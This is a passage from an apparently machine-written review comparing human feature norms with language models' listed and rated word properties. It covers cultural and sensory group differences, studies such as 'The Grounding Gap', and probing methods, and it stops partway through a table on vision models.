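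### Culture, expertise or the question

Two further experiments count against the explanation that the Menominee experts know more about ecology. When fourteen experts from each group sorted the fish by shared habitat, the groups did not differ reliably. In a slower interview about a year after the hour-long session, experts had about 30 seconds for each pair of fish, compared with 6 to 10 seconds for each item before, and the gap in reported relations nearly closed. On the same 34 pairs, the majority-culture average rose from 17.3 relations to 29.3, while the Menominee average rose only from 28.3 to 32.6.

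Medin and colleagues conclude that the groups have much the same knowledge but organise it differently, so that ecological facts come to mind more readily for the Menominee. With fourteen people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Many people also took part in both the fast and slow sessions, and some may have thought about the questions in between. But neither problem easily explains such a large increase in one group and so little change in the other.

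Expertise, as well as culture, affects how people sort. When the team gave the sorting task to less expert fishermen from the majority culture, they based 41% of their reasons on family or appearance, compared with 62% among the experts, and 43% on human purposes, compared with 32%. Less expert Menominee fishermen gave ecological reasons about as often as Menominee experts did. The type of expertise also matters. In an earlier study of American tree experts, landscapers tended to group trees by their uses, while park maintenance workers sorted them more as taxonomists do.

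That leaves culture as the most likely source of the Menominee emphasis on ecology, though "culture" here includes both practices and values. The Menominee experts fish more for food and the other experts more for sport, and Menominee tradition holds that people should take only what they need. The Menominee experts also differed among themselves, and about half disapproved of spear-fishing for walleyes, which their tribe allows. Medin and Atran warn against treating culture as an explanation in itself, because saying that the Itza' differ "because they are Itza'" explains nothing.

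Property listing is much more like the first sorting task than the direct question about habitat, because people choose what to mention. The majority-culture experts would probably list few ecological features and the Menominee experts many. A model that matched the Menominee norm would therefore appear wrong when compared with the majority-culture norm, even though both groups would accept most of its statements as true.

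### What deaf people list

Comparing people with different senses is a test directly relevant to language models. For *Functional reorganization of the conceptual brain system after deafness in early childhood*, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018) asked 18 deaf and 18 hearing Germans to write down properties of 120 objects and animals. Sixteen of the deaf participants had lost their hearing by age two and the rest by age five. None had ever had a cochlear implant, and all described German sign language as their native language.

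The researchers classified each property by type and calculated each type's share of a person's answers. Hearing participants gave an average of 2.5 properties per concept, and deaf participants gave 2.0. Multiplying these averages by the shares gives a rough estimate of how many properties of each type people wrote per concept.

| Type of property | Deaf: share | Hearing: share | Deaf: approximate number per concept | Hearing: approximate number per concept |
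|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 32% | 26% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Own actions ("can be patted") | 14% | 6% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Sound | 4% | 8% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| General associations ("Alps" for *cow*) | 15% | 36% | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Trumpp and Kiefer conclude that visual and motor information partly makes up for the missing sound. The approximate counts support this for actions but not for vision, because both groups listed roughly the same number of visual properties. Visual properties made up a larger share of deaf participants' answers because these participants listed far fewer general associations.

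The shortage of associations may have more to do with writing than with deafness. Deaf participants answered in written German, which was not their native language, and the researchers gave everyone unlimited time because they expected some to find writing harder. Someone who finds writing laborious might well leave out an association such as "Alps". Trumpp and Kiefer decided against signed answers partly to give both groups the same task, but as a result the lists reflect the language of the answer as well as the person's senses.

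Deaf participants mentioned sounds in their lists, but less than half as often as hearing participants. But in a separate task, they were as accurate as hearing participants at deciding whether pictured objects were living or non-living, with error rates of 1.9% and 2.9%.

### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth can't perceive colour through their other senses. *Consensus Paper* (Banks, Borghi and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that many of them nevertheless know how colours are organised, for example that red is closer to orange than to green, and can reason about why things have the colours they do. In one small study, twelve people blind from birth judged colours much as sighted people did on many emotional scales, though their judgements varied a good deal from person to person.

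Colour-blind men linked colours to emotions much as other men did, whether they saw colour words or patches of colour. Banks and colleagues take this to mean that colour-blind men rely more on shared knowledge about colours than on what they see at that moment.

Brain imaging shows that blind and sighted people both represent general knowledge about colour in part of the temporal lobe, but sighted people also represent it in the visual cortex. Tests limited to colour similarity, or to the emotion associated with yellow, might not detect this difference.

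### Whether a text-only model's mistakes are "non-human"

These findings give another reason to doubt Conde and colleagues' view that models are poor at rating the sensory side of words because they have no bodies. Blind people can learn a lot about colour from other people's words without ever seeing it, so a model's lack of eyes is not enough to explain a wrong answer about which colours are alike.

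A shortage of sensory features is also not enough to call a model's concepts non-human. Suppose a text-only model mentions sounds in 4% of its answers, while hearing people do so in 8%. The model's share would equal that of the deaf participants, whose concepts are obviously human. To show that the model's concepts are non-human, a researcher would need evidence that it differs from hearing people in some way that deaf people do not, for example by denying that cows moo when asked directly.

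The comparison is also limited because blind people have sensory experience that a text-only model lacks. A blind person who learns about colour from conversation can still touch, hear and move around, and can use that experience to make sense of what others say. Blind people's extensive knowledge of colour shows that vision is not necessary for this knowledge, but it leaves open whether text is enough for a system with no senses. Models that also take images are a different case, since they receive visual information but lack the other senses and cannot handle things.

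### Putting human groups next to the model

A norm from another country, like one from a second laboratory, can serve as a benchmark for a model. For example, a model's pairwise similarities might correlate at 0.55 with an American norm, while those from a second American sample correlate with it at 0.75. The model falls short of the second sample by 0.20. If a norm from another country correlates with the American one at 0.60, it falls short by 0.15, so most of the model's shortfall is matched by a difference between two groups of people.

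The researcher also has to compare the model with the second country's norm, because its correlation with the American norm says almost nothing about this. Write A and B for the two norms and M for the model. The three correlations have to be mathematically consistent, which means that r(M, B) must lie between

r(M, A) · r(A, B) ± √[(1 − r(M, A)²) · (1 − r(A, B)²)]

With correlations of 0.55 and 0.60, the model's correlation with the other country's norm could be anywhere from about −0.34 to 1.00. The model could match that norm almost perfectly, which would mean that, by this measure, it shares the concepts that one human group reports. It could also be unlike both norms, in which case it may have a pattern that no human group has, although a third norm could still match it.

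The groups must do the same task for such a comparison to be fair, because differences in method would increase the distance between their norms and make the model look better than it should. The fish experiments suggest asking each group, and the model, in more than one way, since the difference between the groups of fishing experts disappeared when they were asked directly where fish live. If a model never mentions habitat when it describes fish, the next step is to ask it the same question.

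Differences between groups do not excuse every departure from a norm. Deaf and hearing people, Menominee and majority-culture fishermen, and speakers of Finnish and English would all agree that a horse has eyes. FLAN-T5 answered "no" when asked whether it does, which was a mistake by the standards of any of these groups, and collecting more norms would not change that.

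## Models asked to list or rate properties

FLAN-T5 answered a yes-or-no question about horses incorrectly. Other researchers have given models the tasks used to collect the human norms, listing whatever properties come to mind or rating words on fixed scales. The same model can seem very unlike people when it lists properties but fairly similar to them when it rates words.

### GPT-3 and everyday objects

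Hansen and Hebart (2022), in *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, tested whether a language model could take over the slow work of compiling norms. Because OpenAI's GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, they wrote three questions about the properties of objects, answered them with features from McRae's norms, and added a question about a new object for GPT-3 to answer. They repeated this 30 times for each of 1,854 objects, using different examples in each run, much as if 30 people had taken part.

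Software then merged the answers and dropped features that appeared in only a few runs, which left about 67 features per object, compared with 13 in McRae's norms. Hansen and Hebart also sorted samples of the features by hand into types, such as visual, functional and encyclopedic, and found a similar mix in GPT-3's lists and human ones. GPT-3 gave more functional features than the CSLB participants. It differed less from McRae's participants, whose answers had served as its examples.

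The lists also predicted human similarity judgements well. On 317 objects, similarities computed from GPT-3's features correlated with people's judgements at 0.62, compared with 0.63 for the CSLB norms and 0.56 for McRae's. GPT-3's features and the CSLB norms explained the same 35% of the variation in the judgements, and each explained only another 4% or 5% that the other did not.

Hansen and Hebart note that the three examples may have led GPT-3 to imitate the way people list features. The similarity test is also lenient, since two tables can place *lamb* close to *sheep* for different reasons. Although GPT-3's lists predicted similarity well, people would not necessarily have written the same features.

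### What models list for abstract nouns

A May 2026 study of abstract nouns, such as *justice* and *theory*, had much less favourable results. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated two human listing studies with 21 models, ranging from small open models to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models of early 2026.

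The first human study, by Harpaintner and colleagues (2018), was in German. Ten people wrote four properties for each noun. Chlapanis and colleagues used English translations of 293 of the nouns and ran each model ten times, also asking for four properties per noun. They sorted every answer into one of four categories. For *sympathy*, for example, "hug" counts as sensorimotor, "friends" as social, "joy" as an internal state and "sun" as a verbal association.

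| | Internal states and emotion | Verbal associations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% |

All 21 models showed the same general pattern of too few internal states and too many verbal associations. The name "verbal associations" is a little misleading, because the category combines loosely related words, such as "sun" for *sympathy*, with any abstract property that describes the concept. A coder could put "fairness" for *justice* there, although fairness is arguably what justice is about. The table therefore shows that models give too many abstract or loosely related answers, but not that they rely on words that often occur together.

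To compute the main score, Chlapanis and colleagues calculated each category's share of the answers to each noun, correlated the human shares with the model's across all the nouns, and averaged the four categories' correlations. A model that gave exactly 20 percentage points more verbal associations than people for every noun would still have a correlation of 1 in that category. A low score means that the model gives its emotional, social or sensory answers to different nouns than people do.

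The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored only 0.38, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. Larger models did no better than small ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 came last with 0.20, below the 4-billion version.

In the second human study, by Kelly and colleagues (2024), people gave five clues that would help a partner identify a word. The instructions ruled out mere associations, such as "cat" for *dog*. The best model reached 0.37 on the study's 235 abstract words, against a ceiling of 0.92, so the low match isn't peculiar to one set of instructions. This study sorted answers into different categories, with none for verbal associations, so we can't use it to confirm that models produce too many of them.

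On abstract words, the frontier models' answers also correlated much more closely with one another than with people's. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect overlapping training data and similar training methods. On the 119 concrete words in Kelly's study, the correlations between models and people were about as high as those between models. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. But the best score on concrete words was 0.53, far below the ceiling of 0.92, so it is safer to say that the gap is larger for abstract ones.

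### Could the method explain the gap?

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model, sorted the answers in the first experiment. To check the sorting, two of the researchers independently labelled 2,077 answers from the three frontier models. They agreed with each other on 69% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.59. Replacing Gemini's labels with human ones changed the models' average score by only 0.014.

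This check rules out a large bias peculiar to Gemini, but two equally unreliable coders could lower a correlation by the same amount. A standard correction gives an idea of how much unreliable coding might matter:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If the human and model shares each had a reliability of only 0.59, the value of kappa, correcting for this would raise the best score from 0.375 to about 0.64 (0.375/0.59). The true reliabilities are probably higher, because each share pools many answers, so random coding errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

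The human ceiling of 0.97 for the German study may be too high. Chlapanis and colleagues had to estimate it from published summaries, whereas they calculated the ceiling of 0.92 for Kelly's study from individual answers. Kelly's study had about thirty people per word, and the German study had ten per noun. By the Spearman-Brown formula, groups of ten people who agree as well as Kelly's participants would reach only about 0.80. The German participants may have been more consistent, but it would be surprising if a third as many people gave a more reliable average. Even if the ceiling is 0.80, the best model's score is less than half of it.

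The researchers did not directly test the effect of language. German speakers answered in German about German nouns, while the models answered in English about translations. Two nouns were dropped because their translations duplicated others, so some distinctions were lost. Kelly's instructions were in English and the scores were just as low, so translation is unlikely to be the main cause, but it could still lower the scores in the first experiment. Giving the models the original nouns and instructions in German would show whether it does, and having English speakers describe the translated nouns would provide a fairer ceiling.

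Chlapanis and colleagues did test several other explanations:

| Possible cause | Test | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Four answers are too few | Ask three frontier models for 8 or 12 | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| The wording is too neutral | Ask for what an ordinary person would associate with the word | 0.30 to 0.34 |
| The wording is too impersonal | Ask for memories of personal experience | 0.16 to 0.24 |
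| One model lacks the variety of ten people | Pool the answers of all 21 models | 0.39 |
| Chat training changes the answers | Compare two small models before and after it | Before: 0.41 and 0.45; after: 0.37 and 0.36 |

Verbal associations made up a smaller share of longer lists, falling from 45% of GPT-5.4's answers when it gave four to 35% when it gave twelve. Human lists also tend to begin with word associations, so some of the difference between models and people may come from the models stopping early. However, internal states never exceeded 17% of the answers, about half the human share.

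Chlapanis and colleagues found that ten runs of one model produced about as stable a profile as the human group did, and that pooling all 21 models barely improved the match. The pooled result addresses the objection that ten runs of one model are more like ten answers from one person than answers from ten people. But the models resemble one another, so pooling 21 of them adds less variety than pooling 21 people would.

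Chat training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, probably contributes to the gap. Before chat training, the two small models scored higher than any of the 21 chat-trained models and listed more internal states. The comparison is imperfect because models without chat training needed three worked examples to follow the task. When the researchers chose examples that favoured one category, these models' answers shifted towards it by 6 to 8 percentage points. The models listed far too many verbal associations before and after chat training.

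### The same models asked for ratings

Chlapanis and colleagues then gave the 21 models a rating task that Troche and colleagues published in 2017. People had rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, sound, emotion, morality, social relevance and time. For each scale, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with a statement such as "I relate this word with human emotion". The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with the human ratings, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.87.

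| | Listing: 293 abstract nouns | Listing: 235 abstract words | Listing: 119 concrete words | Rating: 751 nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ceiling | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

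Gemma 3 27B came last of 21 models in the first listing experiment but eighth at rating properties. Llama 3.1 70B, the best model in the first listing experiment, came fifteenth on the abstract words in the second. So neither listing score reliably shows which model has the most human-like concepts.

The rating task included concrete nouns, which might have made it easier, so Chlapanis and colleagues also compared the two tasks on the 93 nouns found in both, using only the three kinds of content that both cover. On average, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling in rating and 32% in listing. The listing figure would still be below 40% if the listing ceiling were 0.80 instead of 0.97.

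Models seldom list emotion and other internal states for abstract nouns, but their ratings of these properties agreed well with people's. Even Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model on the rating task overall, had a correlation of 0.59 with people on these scales. Size mattered much more on the sensory scales, where Gemma's average correlation rose from −0.09 in the 4-billion-parameter version to 0.70 in the 27-billion-parameter one. Even strong models often did poorly when rating a word's link to one's own movement, with correlations of 0.39 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

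### Features inside two small models

If models can rate the emotional side of a word, that emotional information might also be active inside them while they list properties. Chlapanis and colleagues looked for it in the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each item, or internal feature, responds to one recognisable kind of content.

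The researchers began with 425 nouns that scored high in existing norms for sensory strength, emotion, social relevance or abstractness. For each noun, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote ten sentences ending in that noun. The researchers removed the noun and recorded which of Gemma's internal features were active at the point where Gemma would have to supply it. A feature became a candidate for a category if it was typically active for at least five of the category's nouns. They then asked Gemma for properties of the 751 nouns from the rating task and correlated each candidate's activity with the human ratings.

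For most scales, the best candidate correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Picking the best of many candidates inflates these figures only a little here, because with 751 nouns even the best of ten thousand unrelated features would typically reach only about 0.15. It is harder to tell what the features respond to. One that correlated with sensory ratings at 0.58 seems to respond to food and eating, and one that correlated with social ratings at 0.38 seems to respond to family relations. Each topic goes with high ratings on its scale but covers only a small part of it.

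Gemma 3 4B also repeated the first listing task with single features fixed at a high level. Raising the "internal" feature increased the share of internal-state answers by 9.4 percentage points, and raising the "social" feature increased the share of social answers by 14.7 points, so the features influence what the model lists. Without the intervention, 22.7% of the model's answers were about internal states, so the first increase would bring that share to about 32%, almost exactly the human share. The model could still list emotions for the wrong nouns, however, so matching the human share does not make its answers human-like.

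Gemma 3 4B's sensory ratings had almost no relation to people's, but its internal features tracked the human ratings. A model can therefore rate or list properties poorly even when it has at least some of the relevant information. Chlapanis and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because both models belong to the same family.

### Ratings of sensation and movement

Rating studies differ on how well models match people's sensory ratings. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini with the Glasgow and Lancaster norms, using 4,442 words for the sensory and movement scales. They collected the GPT ratings in mid-2023. The models generally matched people's average ratings well on the Glasgow scales, less well on the sensory scales and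 worst on the movement scales.

Xu and colleagues also compared the models with individual people. For each scale, they correlated the ratings of pairs of people, then correlated each model's ratings with those of each person. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other.

| Scales | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
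|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

On vision, touch and the use of the hands, GPT-4's answers were closer to individual people's answers than those people's answers were to one another. This can happen when a model's answers are close to the human average. Every success on the senses and movement came from GPT-4, so the general conclusion about "models" depends heavily on the three weaker models.

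The wording of the question may also matter. The models kept replying to the Lancaster questions that they have no body, so Xu and colleagues changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience". The models therefore estimated what people in general experience, whereas the human raters had reported their own experience. Conde and colleagues kept the original wording ("To what extent do you experience by tasting"). Gemma-2-9B answered 0.01 for *lemon*, which is accurate for a program that cannot taste anything, though absurd as a claim about lemons. GPT-4o answered the same question much as people did, so the wording can't explain everything, but it is a reason not to read Gemma's answer as ignorance about lemons.

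A model's score can vary widely between two norms that measure the same quality. Gemini's ratings of arousal, or how exciting a word is, correlated with people's at 0.66 on the Glasgow norms but only 0.15 on another norm that Xu and colleagues used as a check. The human ratings in the two norms correlated at 0.60. GPT-4 scored 0.66 on the Lancaster scale for the hands and arms but 0.88 on a separate norm about grasping, perhaps because grasping is a more definite action.

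Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images helps models give more human-like ratings. GPT-4 improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on scales closely linked to vision in people's ratings. But the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published enough about their training to separate the causes. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two pairs of more similar models, each with a text-only Qwen3 and an image-trained Qwen3-VL. In both pairs, the text-only model gave more human-like ratings. The models in each pair may also differ in other parts of their training, so neither study isolates the effect of images.

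Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, studied 695 words that children learn early, such as *grandma* and *hello*. They chose these partly because such words depend on physical and social experience, which should make differences between people and models easier to see. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.1) rated the words on 21 scales. All four models' ratings correlated above 0.82 with people's ratings for concreteness, how easily a word calls up an image, and how easily a body can interact with the thing the word names. All four did poorly on arousal, with correlations below 0.45, and on iconicity, which is how much a word sounds like what it means.

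Hagihara and Miyazawa suggest that the models may fail because they lack a body. This is plausible for iconicity, because the human raters said each word aloud. But bodily interaction was among the scales the models did best on, so lacking a body does not predict well where they fail. The models did worst on function words. People judged "in" and "more" to be more concrete than "of" and "because", while the models rated nearly all function words as equally abstract.

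A high correlation can also hide differences in how models and people use the rating scale. GPT-4o-mini ordered the words much as people did on bodily interaction (correlation 0.83) but distributed its ratings quite differently across the scale. In an example from Conde and colleagues, people rated the concreteness of *bicycle* at 6.81 and *bid* at 3.42, while a small Llama model gave 4.73 and 4.50, and GPT-4o gave 7 and 2.96. Both models ordered the words correctly, but the Llama model nearly erased the difference and GPT-4o exaggerated it. Hagihara and Miyazawa also found that the models' ratings varied less over ten runs than human ratings vary from person to person, so repeated runs do not reproduce human disagreement.

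### What training and context can change

Training on human ratings can close much of the sensory gap. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Lancaster ratings and tested it on other words. The correlation between the model's pairwise similarities and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the English correlation, to 0.58. The model improved without acquiring senses, so its earlier low score doesn't show that a model needs a body to produce such ratings.

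However, the improvement depended on the format of the training data. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about the senses instead of ratings, its ratings hardly improved. Practice on ratings therefore probably teaches the model, in part, how to turn knowledge into numbers on a particular scale. High agreement with a published norm is also weaker evidence that a model shares human concepts if it has already learned from that norm or a similar one.

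Part of a mismatch may come from presenting words alone. In *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026), 921 people rated how strongly properties apply to a word, either by itself or in a sentence. A knife suggests harm in a sentence about someone cutting himself, but cooking in a sentence about vegetables. On a scale from 0 to 6, people's ratings averaged 2.67 in sentences written to weaken a property, 3.23 for isolated words, and 4.23 in sentences written to strengthen the property. The averaged ratings of four open models also rose, from 1.58 in the weakening sentences to 3.54 in the strengthening ones. When a person and a model rate an isolated word differently, they may agree about the thing but interpret the word as describing different situations.

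Kolling and colleagues report that the models reached 75% to 81% of the human ceiling. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Chlapanis and colleagues because the two teams define the ceiling differently. Kolling and colleagues use the score a perfect model could reach, while Chlapanis and colleagues use how well one human sample predicts another, which is lower. For isolated words, the models' correlation of 0.73 is 80% of the first ceiling and 87% of the second.

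Some recent papers test older models. Kolling and colleagues published in October 2026 but used open models from 2024. *The Grounding Gap* predates the models released in the second half of 2026, so its exact scores may not apply to them. The closest newer evidence comes from *CogGym* (September 2026), a collection of human cognition experiments for testing models, though it does not test feature norms. On its text experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro fit average human answers best, with an R² of 0.59 against a human reference of 0.93. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.55. Newer models do not always give more human-like answers, since GPT-5.2 scored 0.51 and the much older GPT-4o scored 0.52.

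### Why listing and rating disagree

People and models asked to list properties give only a few, so whether they list one property depends on how strong the others are. Someone who can give four answers for *justice* has to leave out most of what they know about it. Suppose the next answer will be either a feeling, such as anger, or an abstract property, such as fairness, and the probability of each is proportional to e raised to its strength. If the two are equally strong, the feeling comes next half the time. If fairness becomes one unit stronger, the feeling comes next only 27% of the time, even though the link between justice and anger is as strong as before. An emotion rating measures only that link, so it need not change. People or models with similar knowledge can therefore produce very different lists because of small differences in which properties come first.

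A rating question also tells the model which kind of property to consider. When asked how strongly emotion relates to *justice*, the model doesn't have to bring up emotion itself. The majority-culture fishing experts in Wisconsin likewise seldom brought up habitat themselves but could sort fish by it when asked. A gap between listing and rating is therefore not, by itself, a sign of non-human concepts.

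To find out whether the models' gap is unusual, researchers could measure the same gap in people. For nouns that appear in both kinds of norm, they could check whether people list more emotions for the nouns that people rate as more emotional, then run the same check within each model. If the two human measures correlate strongly and the model's do not, the model differs from people in how its knowledge shapes its answers. Suresh and colleagues' 2023 comparison of three tasks suggests such a difference for concrete things, since people's answers were more consistent across tasks than models' were.

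Whether the rating or the listing results matter more depends on the use. The rating results are more relevant to a psychologist who needs emotion ratings for thousands of nouns and can ask for them directly. Someone who asks an assistant for advice about a fair punishment may not think to ask how the people involved will feel. Listing is closer to that situation because the model has to raise the point unprompted, although listing four words about *justice* is still very different from giving advice about a real case.

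## Looking inside models for listed features and image attributes

A model that never lists feathers as a feature of a robin may still have information about feathers in its internal numbers. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from those numbers. The correct answers come from human data, so errors in a feature norm or a set of crowd labels can lead to wrong conclusions about the model.

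### Probing for feathers

To test a language model for "has feathers", a researcher gets an embedding for each concept in a norm. Older models such as word2vec store one embedding per word. In newer models, a word's embedding depends on the sentence it appears in, so Oneata, Elliott and Frank (*Seeing What Tastes Good*, 2025) averaged each word's embeddings over ten sentences.

The researcher labels each concept 1 if the norm lists feathers for it and 0 if not, sets aside a fifth of the concepts, and trains the probe on the rest. A common type of probe, logistic regression, turns an embedding x into a probability:

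P(has feathers) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels. The probe then predicts the labels of the concepts left out of training. Repeating the procedure, leaving out a different fifth of the concepts each time, tests every concept once. Researchers often report F1 instead of accuracy, because few concepts have feathers and a probe that always predicted "no" would be right most of the time.

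If a probe trained on robins, ducks and eagles correctly predicts that an owl has feathers, it can't have memorised that answer. The owl's embedding must have something in common with those of the other birds, but it need not be information about feathers.

### True answers marked as errors

Suppose that 20 of 100 test concepts have feathers, but people listed feathers for only 12 of them. A probe that picks out exactly the right 20 finds all 12 listed concepts, so its recall is 1. The answer key counts the other eight as false alarms, so its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that count as right, is 12/20. F1 combines the two:

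F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.6 × 1 / 1.6 = 0.75

Even a perfect probe would therefore get only three quarters of the possible score. In *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, Pia Sommerauer and Antske Fokkens point out, for example, that the CSLB norms list "is a bird" for *falcon* but not "is an animal". They got their verified labels from crowd workers, who could also answer "mostly" or "possibly", and left out the disputed and merely possible cases.

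Oneata and colleagues filled the gaps by asking GPT-4o whether each of 278 properties from McRae's norms is a common trait of each of 1,854 objects. The number of concepts with "lays eggs" rose from 39 to 83, and with "tastes good" from 28 to 335. Some of the increase comes from the longer list of objects, since McRae's norms cover only 541, but that is unlikely to explain the twelvefold rise for "tastes good". For ten properties, they checked GPT-4o's answers against the object-property pairs that people had listed, and it had accepted 94% to 100% of them. This check can't detect properties that GPT-4o added wrongly, because a model that accepted every pair would score 100%.

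### A bird detector passes the test

In a feature norm, nearly everything listed with feathers is a bird. A probe that detects birds will therefore do very well on "has feathers", even if all the labels are correct and the model has no information about feathers as such.

Sommerauer and Fokkens expected word2vec not to represent "made of wood", because people seldom mention what a table is made of, but their probe reached an F1 of 0.84. A large share of the negative examples were animals and food, so the probe could succeed just by separating these from furniture and tools. The result for "is black" was also unexpectedly good, and many of the black things were animals.

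To detect such shortcuts, they compared each probe with a simpler method, which averaged the embeddings of the positive examples and accepted the words nearest to that average. This simpler method should work if a property only marks a cluster of similar things. If only the probe succeeds, the embeddings may contain more specific information. The table adds the F1 score for always answering "yes", calculated from the numbers of positive and negative examples.

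| Property | Always "yes" | Nearness | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| has wheels | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| is found in seas | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| is dangerous | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| is used in cooking | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| made of wood | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| is red | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| is yellow | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

For "is dangerous" and "is used in cooking", the nearness baseline did worse than always answering "yes", so beating it is weak evidence. Individual cases are better evidence, because the probes had to tell apart things of broadly the same kind. They classed a rhinoceros, but not a giraffe or a zebra, as dangerous, and a unicycle, but not a sled, as having wheels.

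A within-category test does this systematically by training and testing on one category at a time. Feathers are a poor choice of feature for testing within birds because all birds have them. A researcher could instead use "swims", which is true of penguins but not of robins, or could test feathers by comparing feather-filled pillows with other pillows.

Another option is to shuffle the labels within each category. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control to study which internal states from a model's reasoning help it to answer correctly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states from the same position and trained a second probe on the result. For a norm, "swims" labels would be shuffled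 among the birds, then among the mammals, and so on. Each category keeps its share of swimmers, so a probe that detects only categories should do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. Any reliable advantage on the real labels must come from differences within categories.

### Control tasks and interventions

A powerful probe can also find patterns that say more about the probe than about the model. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

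selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy but also learns random labels with 85% accuracy, its selectivity is only 10 points. Hewitt and Liang found that simple probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on parts of speech. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its method learned random labels with 74% accuracy, which would have made it the least selective of the probes, although other tests indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone.

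Control tasks are less useful for norms because each concept usually appears only once, so *robin* and *duck* can't help predict a random label given to *owl*. Oneata and colleagues therefore define selectivity as the F1 score minus the score expected from knowing only how common a property is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, treats high selectivity as a sign that a model encodes the property. That inference would be too strong for feathers, because a detector that only recognized birds would also have high selectivity.

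Carefully constructed examples can test a probe better than a control task can. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy from pairs of short texts. GPT-4o wrote both texts in each pair on the same sentence pattern, one with the concept and one without, so the probes could not easily rely on sentence structure to tell them apart. The probes distinguished the texts at every layer except the model's input layer, and they still worked when the team cut them to fewer than 80 weights. This makes it unlikely that the probes had mostly learned the distinction themselves rather than reading it from the model's representations.

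Even then, a probe shows only that information is available, and the model may make no use of it. To test for use, a researcher has to change the information and see what happens. One way is to remove the direction that the probe reads from every embedding:

x′ = x − (w · x / |w|²) w

Now w · x′ is 0 for every concept, so the probe's output is the same for a robin and a table. If the model still outputs that robins have feathers, that output depended on something else. If it no longer does, the researcher should check whether it still outputs that robins have beaks, because the deletion may have removed the information that a robin is a bird. Chlapanis and colleagues found this stronger kind of evidence when they raised single internal features in Gemma and its lists of properties changed.

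### From word embeddings to vision models

Early probing studies found that word embeddings capture some properties much better than others. *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?* (Rubinstein et al., 2015) tested four ways of making embeddings from text. The average F-score was 0.73 on properties that define a category, such as being animate, but at most 0.37 on properties such as size and colour. Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, used two sets of norms and found that several standard embeddings missed many prominent perceptual features. Embeddings that mainly recorded categories would be expected to miss a feature like red, which is shared by things as different as tomatoes and fire engines. Sommerauer and Fokkens also had poor results for red and yellow, but their results for "is dangerous"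 suggest that embeddings contain some information that cuts across categories.

Oneata and colleagues extended the comparison to models that process images. They represented each object by the average embedding of its photographs, and trained probes to predict McRae's properties and Binder's seven-level ratings. The results for McRae's properties are scores, so higher is better, but those for Binder's ratings are errors, so lower is better.

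| Model | Training data | F1 above chance (points), McRae properties | Error on Binder ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Images with text | 50.1 | 0.71 |
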